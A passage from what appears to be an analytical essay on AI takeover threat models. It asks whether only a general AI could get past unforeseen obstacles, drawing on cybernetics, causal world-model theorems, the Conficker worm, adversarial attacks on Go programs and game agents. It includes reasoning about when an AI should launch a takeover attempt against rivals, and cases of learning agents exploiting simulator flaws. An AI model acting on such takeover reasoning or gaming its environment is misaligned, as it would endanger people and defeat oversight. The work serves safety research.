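In this scenario there may be no plan for obstacles to block, because no AI system has to have the goal of taking over. When a company's attempt to automate a department fails, its managers find another way, or a competitor does. People do much of the improvising, each for their own reasons. Many small attempts can fail without stopping the overall trend, as when a virus evolves past a vaccine.

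Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts leave out conflict. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse, but not the feedback that would slow it down. He expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, possibly well before AI systems can replace them. Expectations alone can change events, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society caused by people's anticipation of very advanced AI, whether or not that AI ever arrives.

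Jedlička overstates how far Kulveit and colleagues ignore resistance. They ask why people would not notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on the economy, culture and government reinforce one another and that those who resist lose out to those who do not. But he is right that they treat opposition mainly as something the process overcomes. His own evidence is largely historical parallels, which he calls mainly heuristic. These parallels make it likely that a gradual handover would meet organised opposition, but they do not show that the opposition would win.

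A gradual handover could end in a takeover as defined here, but delegation alone would not be one, because people who can take decisions back from AI systems have not lost control. Sienicki and Sienicki count the loss as permanent only once people have no realistic way of restoring their influence. To be a takeover, the handover would also have to go against the will of most people. That may be unclear while they are still choosing convenient services, and becomes clearer if they later try to reverse the change and can't.

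So it is probably false that every route to takeover must get past unforeseen obstacles. This only partly weakens the objection's conclusion, because a gradual takeover still requires AI with a wide range of abilities. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish AI from earlier machines, which automated narrow tasks and left people free to move to other work. Their mechanism depends on AI competing with people across nearly all cognitive work. One narrow system could not do that, although a large collection of them might. Sotala's version of a gradual takeover begins with companies and governments voluntarily handing over various functions to narrow systems. Upgrades then give some of these systems general intelligence, and they eventually make all the decisions.

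Sotala also describes a route that requires a less broadly capable AI. A company might follow an AI strategic adviser's recommendations so consistently that employees feared losing their jobs for going against them. The adviser would officially remain confined but in practice be in control. People would carry out its advice and deal with most of the surprises, so even a fairly narrow adviser could have a great deal of influence. But to turn one company's influence into lasting control over humanity, the adviser would have to foresee how rivals and governments would react, or at least respond well when they did.

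### Crucial capabilities

Sotala also disputes the idea that an AI must be broadly superior to be dangerous. It might have only the "crucial capabilities" that a world takeover requires and be unremarkable at everything else. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, each of which could do major damage. The skill an AI would need in any of them depends on the defences it faced. A biological attack that would devastate a poorly prepared world might achieve little in one that could detect outbreaks and produce vaccines quickly. Sotala writes in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* that crucial capabilities could emerge at any point between near-term narrow AI and superintelligence.

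Sotala distinguishes two levels of advantage. An AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, if its technology and other assets are enough for complete world domination. It has a major strategic advantage if they are enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he defines as a risk of serious worldwide harm with at least ten million deaths.

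A narrow system could plausibly reach the lower level, at least if people gave it the access it needed. A system superhuman at designing diseases, or at disabling power grids, might kill ten million people without encountering anything outside its field. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that limited systems can be hard to control when people deploy them widely or connect them to important decisions. But such a catastrophe would not be a takeover. Decisive advantage requires the AI to prevail over everyone still able to resist, and they would now know that they were under attack and probably what kind of attack it was. For the disease specialist, the obstacles after the first outbreak would include armies, closed borders and people who had disconnected its computers. Crucial capabilities therefore make narrow systems look much more dangerous, but they are little evidence that one could take over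 alone.

The distinction also affects when an AI would act. A system that expected its chances to improve might wait, but Sotala points out that a rival might move first. Suppose an attempt now has a 12 percent chance of success and an attempt next year would have a 40 percent chance, but there is an 80 percent chance that a rival will act in the meantime and make success impossible. Waiting then gives the system only an 8 percent chance of success, so it does better by acting at once, even though it will probably fail. In one of Sotala's scenarios, several AI systems reason this way and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. A narrow system would be unlikely to work this out, since predicting what rival AI systems will do takes knowledge well beyond disease design or computer security. It could still cause the same damage if its operators set it loose or if it had learned to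 attack whenever it could.

Repeated attempts make the premise less reassuring. If ten systems independently tried to take over, each with the 12 percent chance from the worked example, at least one would succeed about 73 percent of the time. The attempts would not be independent, because people would learn from the first one, shut down similar systems and strengthen their defences, which would lower the chances of the rest. But Sotala suggests that a catastrophe could also weaken institutions and make it harder for countries to coordinate and plan ahead. A narrow system that failed to take control could therefore remove some of the obstacles facing a later, more capable system.

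## Whether adapting to surprises requires a general system

The objection's second premise is that getting past unforeseen obstacles takes improvising across many domains. This combines the claim that nothing simpler than improvising would work with the claim that the improvising has to draw on many fields of knowledge. Mathematical results about control and learning bear on how much knowledge an adaptable system needs, and the examples of viruses and computer worms bear on whether it needs any.

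### How many responses a system needs

Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, set out the oldest relevant result, the law of requisite variety. A regulator is anything that holds a quantity near a target despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. Under the law, a regulator needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that call for different ones.

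Ashby illustrates the law with a game. An opponent picks a row, which stands for a disturbance. The regulator sees the row and then picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator can always produce the outcome *a* by answering row 1 with β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ. Without column γ, it cannot produce *a* when the opponent picks row 3. No letter appears twice in any column, so each response produces the desired outcome against only one disturbance. By the same reasoning, a regulator with four responses could handle at most four of twelve such disturbances.

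Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a general formula:

V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Here V(D), V(R) and V(E) measure the variety of the disturbances, the responses and the outcomes. K is buffering, which is passive protection that absorbs disturbances without a response, as thick walls do for a house. Variety is usually the logarithm of the number of possibilities, so subtracting one variety from another is equivalent to dividing those numbers. Without buffering, twelve disturbances and four responses leave at least three outcomes, when the goal is only one.

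Ashby's law seems to favour the objection, since human opponents can create an enormous variety of disturbances, but it counts responses regardless of their domain. A narrow system can therefore have a huge variety of responses and still lack the one it needs. For example, a program that types 20-character commands using 30 different characters has more than 10^29 possible responses, none of which would send a letter by courier. The system also has to pick the right response. The regulator in Ashby's game knows the whole table and sees the opponent's move before replying, whereas a system facing an unforeseen obstacle may not know what has happened or what its own moves would now do.

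A system can also manage with very few responses if each of them works against many disturbances. A bacterium searching for food and avoiding poisons has only two: it can increase or decrease its random movement. It still copes with a complicated environment, because moving away at random works well enough against almost any danger. Principia Cybernetica Web uses this example to reject the popular version of the law of requisite variety, in which a controller always needs at least as much variety as its surroundings. Similarly, an AI system with hidden copies in many countries could lose a data centre without having to respond.

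### What robust agents must know

Picking the right response seems to require knowledge of the thing being controlled. In 1970, Ashby and Roger Conant published a theorem often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem shows only that some ideal regulator always responds in the same way to the same state. A regulator that did the same thing in every state would meet that condition.

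Put plainly, Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that copes well with a large enough range of changes to its environment, without retraining, must have learned what causes what in that environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor cannot learn by making random decisions and seeing who recovers, so to make good decisions straight away, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

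In the formal version, Richens and Everitt describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, which consists of a set of variables, arrows showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. The agent observes some of the variables, makes one decision and receives a payoff U. Richens and Everitt assume that the decision doesn't alter the variables that determine the payoff, as when a doctor only assesses a patient's risk, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves.

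A shift, written σ, changes the value of a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, or picks at random among several such changes. The agent knows which shift has occurred. Its regret is the gap between its average payoff and the best possible one, and the theorem applies if the regret never exceeds some limit δ:

E[U | agent's policy under σ] ≥ E[U | best policy under σ] − δ, for every shift σ

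If the best possible average payoff after some shift is 10 and δ is 1, the agent must average at least 9. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet the assumptions, the agent's decisions under the various shifts contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. The reconstruction is exact when δ is zero. When δ is small, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to keep its regret low.

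The proof finds the points where the agent changes its decision. Suppose treating a patient gains 3 points under one shift and loses 1 point under another, and an experimenter chooses between the shifts at random. An ideal agent starts treating once the favourable shift has a probability above one in four, because at that point the expected gain and the expected loss are equal. An observer who found this switching point would learn that the gain is three times the loss, and could work out the whole network from enough such points.

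Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a companion theorem about agents that pursue many different goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. A goal may consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or offer a choice between such sequences. The agent has to achieve each goal with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. If it does, an observer can estimate from its choices the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

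√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

This proof treats the agent's choices between goals as bets. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70 percent of the time. The experimenter asks the agent to choose between two goals for the next 100 pulls, that the door opens at most k times or that it opens more than k times. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it, so the value of k at which it switches gives an estimate of the probability. The estimate improves as the goal length, n, increases. For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with a δ of 0.1, the error is at most about 0.24 when n is 11 and about 0.07 when n is 101.

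An agent that pursues only goals it can reach with its next action doesn't need this kind of model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent, which chooses perfectly among these goals even though one can learn nothing about the probabilities from its choices. An agent needs the model when it has to plan several steps ahead, as it certainly would in a takeover attempt.

Later work has removed some of the less realistic assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the 2024 theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect the environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the companion theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and showed that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What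 Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) required agents to do well only on average, rather than on every goal. This matters because real agents fail completely at some things. In a small simulated environment, Richens and colleagues had already trained an agent that failed completely at some goals, and still recovered a fairly accurate model from its choices.

### How far the theorems support the premise

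None of these results requires the model to span every domain. The doctor on the new ward has to understand diseases and treatments, not banking. Richens and Everitt conclude that any medical AI would need the same understanding to adapt as well as the doctor does, and such a system could be narrow. Nayebi makes the general point that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions that are "never tested by the goals". The theorems therefore support the claim that coping with a wide range of surprises in some environment takes a good understanding of that environment. They contradict the stronger claim that coping with surprises always takes a general system.

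The 2024 theorem is more relevant to the objection than its companion, because in a takeover attempt the goal stays the same while opponents change the environment. It gives an objector a fairly strong argument. The agent's model has to cover everything that influences its payoff. If the payoff is lasting control over humanity, that includes police forces, power stations, public opinion and the loyalty of soldiers. A system that could cope with any change in these would have to understand all of them, and no narrow system does. The need for such broad understanding comes from the goal rather than the theorem, but it seems reasonable to say that this goal requires it.

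The weak point is the requirement to adapt to "any change to any of these". A real attempt would meet only some changes, and the system would only have to succeed, not stay close to the best possible result after every change. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would need only part of the causal model. Competent agents can also be ignorant of rare events, because the error bound in the companion theorem allows an estimate of a very small probability to be wrong by a large factor. Many unforeseen obstacles are presumably rare events.

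Real obstacles are also harder than the theorem's shifts in other ways. The agent in the theorem knows what has changed, while a system whose plan has just failed usually has to find out. Richens and Everitt also say that their shifts don't naturally represent the arrival of new variables, such as a courier service that the defenders set up after the system's training. Perfect knowledge of the old environment might not be enough to handle a new variable.

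Both theorems concern agents that adapt without retraining. An agent that can experiment after a change might start with a poor model and improve it. Richens and colleagues think some such learning will be unavoidable in environments too complicated to model in advance, but they add that its speed is limited by how fast the agent can interact with the world.

### Skill trained on the task and skill carried over

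The theorems describe what an adaptable agent has to know but not how it could learn it. Filan (2022), in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, asked Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, what separates general from narrow intelligence. Ngo answered that a system in a narrow domain can memorise many rules of thumb, but a system that has to act over long periods, in varied surroundings or with little data needs something it cannot just memorise.

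Ngo bases this on a distinction between two ways of becoming good at a task. A system can train on the task itself, as a Go program does by playing enormous numbers of games. Or it can carry over skills learned on other tasks, as people do when they take up professions that did not exist when the human brain evolved. He regards these as the ends of a spectrum. For example, AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned board games by playing against itself, and then played against humans, whose style was different. Playing humans could be described as the same task or as a very similar new one.

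He expects direct training to handle many tasks where data is plentiful, possibly including most of the work of doctors, lawyers and mathematicians. Running a company is his example of a job that it probably won't reach first. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and doing any of these well depends on the industry, the company's culture, its competitors, the government and how all of them will change over decades. Nobody can simulate all of this accurately enough to produce training data. There are also far too few chief executives to learn from, since training by trial and error can take billions of steps even on much simpler tasks. Human founders manage without this kind of practice, as Jeff Bezos did with Amazon, the first company he started.

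Axios' *Building and exercising an AI-powered version of you* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has since called the chief executive's job very automatable. This fits Ngo's argument quite well. The assistant the article describes runs on ChatGPT and Claude, general language models that were given one executive's memos and speeches and did not learn the job by running thousands of companies.

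Nobody has ever taken over the world, so there is even less training data for it than for running a company, and simulating it would mean simulating most of society. A developer could train a narrow system directly on parts of the job that have abundant examples, such as breaking into networks or writing persuasive messages, but the system would have no practice at combining these skills when a plan failed. Ngo's argument is about what is practical, and he allows that an enormous engineering effort might train a system directly even on tasks as broad as running a company. But it is a good reason to expect that any system able to improvise its way through a takeover would have learned much of its skill from other tasks, which would make it general or close to it.

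Skill carries over more easily within one domain, so a narrow system can be flexible, and dangerous, inside its own field. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model good enough for one objective in an environment contains the information an agent needs to pursue any other objective defined on the same variables. A medical system that could keep patients alive through any change of treatment would therefore have enough information to work out how to harm them.

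### Adapting without understanding

Evolution shows that adaptation doesn't require knowledge. A virus population can evolve past a vaccine even though neither the population nor any individual virus has a model of the immune system.

The process depends on making many copies. Suppose one copy in a million has an error that lets it escape a vaccine. A thousand copies would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including such a variant, while ten million would almost certainly include one. The virus persists as long as some copies keep spreading, even if all the others fail.

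Blind variation also depends on each small step being useful. If a virus needed two errors to escape, each a one-in-a-million chance and neither useful alone, it would need around a trillion copies. Doctors exploit this when they treat HIV with several drugs at once, since a variant that resists one drug will usually still be vulnerable to the others. Defenders against an AI system could similarly layer precautions so that an attacker gains nothing until it has got past all of them. But an attacker that understood all the layers could plan for them together, which blind variation cannot do.

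### The Conficker worm

A computer worm looks like a man-made version of the same thing, because it copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Conficker, which security researchers discovered in November 2008, infected several million Windows computers. It got in through a flaw that Microsoft had released a fix for about a month earlier. Many owners had not installed it, and infections were densest where pirated copies of Windows were common and few people applied updates. Later versions also spread through USB drives and by guessing weak passwords.

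Conficker's creators had prepared for investigators to seize the server that sent instructions to infected machines, a common way to disable such a network. Each copy of Conficker calculated a new list of internet addresses every day and checked them for instructions, so its creators could regain contact by registering a single address on the list. Researchers took the program apart, calculated the future lists themselves and worked with the organisations that register addresses to block them. Conficker's creators then lengthened the daily list from 250 addresses to 50,000 and gave infected machines an encrypted channel for passing updates directly to one another. The defenders were now at the disadvantage Ashby's law describes, because they needed a response to every address on the list to stop instructions from getting through.

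The defenders contained the Conficker worm largely by cooperating. ICANN (2010), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, described a containment effort lasting nearly a year. Companies, researchers and registries formed the Conficker Working Group. According to iTnews' *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, the group considered its biggest success to be keeping the worm's author from taking control of the infected machines. Its biggest failure was that it could not clean those machines, and it never identified who was responsible. Chapman (2011), in *Headless Conficker worm lives in computers*, described the worm as headless because it was still on infected computers but no one controlled it.

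Conficker is good evidence that a program without any understanding can spread widely and persist for years, but poor evidence that such a program can adapt. Researchers counted five versions between November 2008 and April 2009, and people wrote all of them. The unknown authors seem to have followed the defenders' work and released new versions to fix the weaknesses the defenders were using. No copy altered its own program, so there were no variants for selection to act on, and the worm could improvise only through its authors' changes.

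The worm's victims also improvised. When Conficker infected Greater Manchester Police's computers in early 2010, the force disconnected itself from the national police database for three days, and its officers asked other forces to check vehicles and people for them. Conficker could not detect these measures or respond to them.

A narrow system that was superhuman at writing malicious software could presumably have produced all five versions itself, and much faster. That would remove the worm's dependence on its authors when the obstacles were technical, but it would not help with police officers who had stopped using the database.

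### When failures are cheap

Variation and selection can replace improvising when a system can fail many times without being stopped. Its chances depend on how often an attempt works compared with how often a failure alerts people. Suppose each blind try has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and each failure has a one-in-a-hundred chance of alerting people, who then stop the attempts for good. The system gets past the obstacle before anyone notices only about 9 percent of the time. If only one failure in 10,000 alerts people, it succeeds about 91 percent of the time.

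An improviser whose tries each work half the time would succeed about 99 percent of the time, even with the more sensitive alarm. The difference grows with the number of obstacles. The blind system with the less sensitive alarm would get past all of twenty obstacles about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for the improviser with the more sensitive alarm. These figures are invented, like those in the earlier worked example, and are calculated as if every try were independent.

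Some parts of a takeover attempt would allow many failures. People receive so many fraudulent emails that another million would hardly stand out, and automated probes of computer networks are just as routine. A gradual handover to AI also tolerates failure, since nobody treats the failed steps as attacks. But a hidden attempt probably could not survive many failed bribes to generals, and a worldwide strike would get only one try. Richens and colleagues make a related point about how intelligence might have evolved. If an animal has to solve a problem without repeated attempts, perhaps because a mistake would kill it, it has to perform well from the start, and their theorem implies that it must then have a model of its environment.

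A system could make its mistakes in simulation, where they do little harm, as game-playing programs do when they search through possible moves before making one. This helps only if the simulation behaves like the real situation. A simulation of how generals respond to bribes would need much the same knowledge of people that the system was meant to do without.

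## How specialised game-playing systems cope with surprises

The third premise, that narrow systems cannot improvise across many domains, is hard to test directly, because nobody tests how a Go program handles problems outside Go, such as a power cut. Experiments with games answer the easier question of whether a specialised system copes with surprises within its own speciality. If it often failed even there, it would be unlikely to manage elsewhere. Games suit these tests because their rules are exact and a program can play thousands of times under the same conditions.

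### Training an attacker against a Go program

KataGo, the strongest Go program that anyone can download and study, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how play could continue from those moves. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. Recent versions need only about 64 visits to outplay the best humans.

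Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy against KataGo, meaning a strategy intended only to beat that program by finding its weak points. The policy began with random moves and played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own turns, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. It would have learned little from losing every game, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it on to stronger versions, with more search, whenever it began to win.

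The first attacker led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the rules for computer Go. This worked in 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and training the attacker took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which found what they call the cyclic attack.

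In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In the cyclic attack, the attacker places a small group and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until KataGo can no longer save it, and the attacker captures it.

This attacker won 97 percent of its games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022 using 4,096 visits. Even when KataGo used ten million visits, far more than it needs to beat any human, the attacker won 72 percent. The attacker was a weak Go player that amateurs beat easily, but human experts who studied its games learned to play the attack without a computer's help and used it to beat several of the top Go programs consistently.

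The attacker made only legal moves, so the attack was a surprise within the rules, the kind a specialist ought to handle best. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to judge rings properly, presumably because neither side often exploited the mistake. A person who lost a big group this way would be wary of rings in the next game, but the copy of KataGo kept losing the same way because its network did not change between games.

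### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developer responded by starting some of its training games from positions set up to contain rings. These games made up 0.08 percent of the total when they were introduced in December 2022, and later a few tenths of a percent. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new attackers against each.

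For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained an attacker and a defender for nine rounds, so that the defender faced a series of different attacks. For the third, they changed the type of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and this seemed a plausible reason for its misjudging large rings. They trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With a great deal of search, it played at about the level of top professionals.

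| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings (December 2023 network) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings (December 2023 network) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings (May 2024 network) | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
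| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers took much less computation to train than the programs they beat. After KataGo had practised on rings, the original attacker never won, but more training raised its win rate to 92 percent, using 8 percent as much computation as the defence. The gift attack took 6 percent as much computation as the program it beat. It leads KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where the rule against repeating earlier positions stops KataGo from taking stones back. Against the defender from the nine rounds, the final attacker used 26 percent as much computation as the defender, and the separately trained one used less than 5 percent.

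The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won only 4 percent of games once the defender had 4,096 visits, so looking further ahead can sometimes make up for a weakness in the network. Stopping an attack that had already appeared was fairly easy. In each of the nine rounds, the new defender soon won more than 95 percent of its games against the attacker it had just trained on. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

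The defenders failed to generalise. Human players find the new rings much like the old ones and no harder to deal with, but a network that had learned to handle one kind could still misjudge the next. The transformer also lost, which suggests that convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from training a program only against itself, because an opponent with the same blind spot will never exploit it.

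### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

These win rates are for networks from 2022 to 2024, and KataGo has improved since. A note from April 2025 on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page still described Go networks as weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races, where two groups compete to capture each other first. In 2026 the project adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports that the new networks play significantly better and misread complicated fights less often. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was defeated, which is a reason to doubt that the new design removes the weakness by itself. But the new networks were trained differently, so the old win rates may not apply to them.

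In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, also beat KataGo, but by playing well rather than by exploiting a blind spot. He won a three-game match 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth roughly 17 or 18 points. Other professionals had lost heavily to KataGo with the same head start, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

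Shin lost the first game badly. In the second, he chose a long, complicated opening sequence that settled much of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up, as 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) describes. He won by 4.5 points, then took the deciding game by 11.5 after mostly avoiding fights. The head start and the time limits make this weak evidence about how KataGo compares with people in general, but it is a good example of an opponent adapting between games while the program's network stays the same.

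### A Pokémon agent that people learned to beat

Given enough games, people can find a program's weak points without training another program to attack it. *VGC-Bench* (Angliss, Cui and colleagues, 2025) studies the format of official Pokémon tournaments. Each player brings a team of six creatures, picks four for the battle and commands two at a time. Both players choose their moves simultaneously, and chance affects the results. Angliss and colleagues estimate about 10^139 possible teams, and tactics that suit one team may be useless for another.

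The best agent first learned to imitate human games and then trained against earlier versions of itself, always with the same team. Playing with that team, it beat an intermediate player in all five matches and an advanced player in two of five. It also won matches against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But its human opponents found it noticeably weaker in certain situations, and after enough games in a row, strong players could adapt and beat it.

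A trained exploiter did far better, winning nearly every game. Angliss and colleagues started it from the agent that imitated humans and trained it for three million steps against the finished agent. They got the same result against agents that had trained on 3, 10 and 30 teams, so training on more teams did not make the agents harder to exploit. None of these agents was clearly superhuman, so their defeat is less surprising than KataGo's.

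Training on more teams helped with unfamiliar ones. When Angliss and colleagues gave the agents four teams that none of them had trained on, the agent trained on 30 teams won 67 out of 100 games against the agent trained on one. With the team they had both trained on, it won only 8. So when training is limited, more variety may make a specialised system worse at situations it has already trained on.

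### Changing the rules

All of these experiments used fixed rules, whereas Kejriwal and colleagues changed the rules. They played every pair of 30 strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma against each other for 100 rounds, and repeated the tournament with 20 different payoff tables. They did the same with ten poker strategies, using 1,000 hands for each pair and five changes to the rules. The strategies were fixed scripts written by people, and none received any information about the changes. Each strategy's score was relative to its opponent's, with 0.5 meaning a tie.

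Some changes to the payoffs, such as multiplying them all by 100, did not affect the scores. Others reversed the rankings: when cooperating with a traitor became the most profitable outcome, cooperative strategies rose and treacherous ones fell. The scores of the simplest strategies varied most. Those that always cooperated or always betrayed averaged between about 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the payoffs, while tit-for-tat and its variants stayed within a narrow range. Overall, 28 of the 30 strategies had significantly different scores after the changes.

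Tit-for-tat performs steadily partly because of how it is scored. It copies its opponent's last move, so the number of times it betrays a cooperating opponent and the number of times it is betrayed while cooperating can differ by at most one. It therefore usually finishes with a score close to its opponent's, whatever the payoffs are. That is useful to a player who only wants to avoid losing to a rival, but it would not be enough for a system attempting a takeover, which has to reach a particular outcome.

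In poker, exchanging the players' hands before they were compared had the largest effect, shifting the players' shares of the money by about 0.09 on average. Forcing players either to bet everything or to fold once the first three shared cards were on the table came second, with an average shift of about 0.07. Reshuffling the ranking of hands or of individual cards, or using only the cards from ten upwards, had smaller effects. Strategies that always called or always raised had the widest swings, while some that raised only with strong cards were steady.

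A player that chose its actions at random had the highest average score under the new rules. Kejriwal and colleagues point out that it is hard for a rule change to disrupt a strategy with no pattern. Like the CartPole agent under altered gravity, the random player coped without adapting. The result also suggests that the other poker strategies were not very good. Even before the rules changed, one of the more elaborate strategies took only 24 percent of the money from the random player. The experiments are therefore informative about how much damage different rule changes can do, but only weak evidence about how a highly trained specialist such as KataGo would cope.

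### A frozen agent that kept winning

The best evidence against the objection comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game. Each player starts with a base on a mostly hidden map, builds an army and tries to capture the opponent's base. Both players can move every half second, the map is different each time, and players may attack on one side to hide an army on the other, so a system specialised for this game meets unfamiliar situations all the time.

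Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a week on four graphics processors, using only games against itself. It then played on the public ladder for two months from April 2026, running on a laptop. They kept the same version throughout, so it learned nothing from its games there. It came first in all ten weekly standings and won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent. Against humans in the top rating band, it won about 70 percent.

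The agent also beat the two highest-rated humans, 189–67 and 32–18. The first, whom the community regards as the best player ever, played 249 games against the agent in those two months alone, which gave plenty of time to look for a weakness. The two players met the same version 15 more times between June and September, and the agent won 12 of those games. The sample is small, but it shows no sign that they had found a reliable way to beat the agent. The Pokémon agent's opponents needed far fewer games to find one.

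The agent's internal activity suggests how it coped with what it could not see. Attention in one component of its network tended to settle on the likely location of the enemy base. After the armies had met but before the base was visible, attention was strongest on or next to the correct part of the map on 79 percent of turns, compared with 12 percent for random guessing. Straka and colleagues did not establish that the agent's decisions depended on this component. If they did depend on it, that would fit the theoretical results on robust agents.

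These results show that a frozen specialist can cope with months of inventive human opposition. It may still have an exploitable weakness, because Straka and colleagues tested the agent against people and existing programs rather than against an attacker trained to beat it. KataGo would have done at least as well on a ladder of human players in 2022, when it was losing 97 percent of its games to the cyclic attacker. A few hundred games is also far less practice than a trained attacker gets.

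A defeat on the ladder also had minor consequences. The agent lost some rating points and could start another game a minute later, so winning 82.5 percent of the time was enough to stay at the top.

### Learning systems that surprised their makers

Specialised systems often find solutions that nobody expected, which is a different kind of evidence against the premise. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 such cases from more than 100 researchers. The most famous is move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo played a kind of move on the fifth line that players learn to use only on the third or fourth. Some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game, and human players have since adopted the idea.

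The poker program Libratus beat top professionals in 2017, partly by making bets of around 10,000 dollars when there were only 100 or 200 in the pot. Each evening the professionals received a record of every hand the program had held, far more than players normally learn about an opponent, and they still lost by a wide margin. This is evidence that expert opponents cannot always find a weakness even with unusually good information. But Libratus worked out improvements to its strategy overnight, so the strategy they faced was not fixed.

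Diplodocus, an agent that Meta built for a version of the board game Diplomacy without negotiation, did something that looks more like improvising. Playing as England in one game, it abandoned its entire homeland, so it could build no new units, but it later fought its way back in and finished in a very strong position. A human player watching would probably call this an inspired recovery. The surprise was still within the rules of the game, and the agent recovered with moves it had practised.

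Other cases come closer to breaking the rules. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the seekers were supposed to use ramps to climb over walls, but the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place. The seekers then learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the hiders' shelter, which worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along when they were not touching the ground. In a StarCraft II experiment, agents learned to run outside the area where the researchers' software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over their units and fought the battle fairly competently.

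Nobody had foreseen these solutions, but most of them appeared during training, over a very large number of games. This is more like a virus evolving past a vaccine than a person improvising around an obstacle. When the researchers put walls around the hide-and-seek arena to stop the hiders from running away, and then trained the agents further, the agents found new tricks. These cases don't show what a finished agent would have done if someone had added the walls in the middle of its only game. They do show that specialised learning can be very inventive when failures do little harm, and that developers are poor at predicting which obstacles a trained system will already know how to get past.

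Skills learned in a simulation do not always carry over to the real game. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent for the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the game. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitation monsters from firing, and even put out fireballs as they formed. These tricks exploited errors in the imitation and would have been useless in the real game.

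### What separates the successes from the failures

How well specialised game-playing systems cope with surprises depends mainly on whether the rules stay the same and whether the opponent has trained against that particular system. These systems do very well when the rules are fixed and they face people playing normally, even though those people keep producing new situations.

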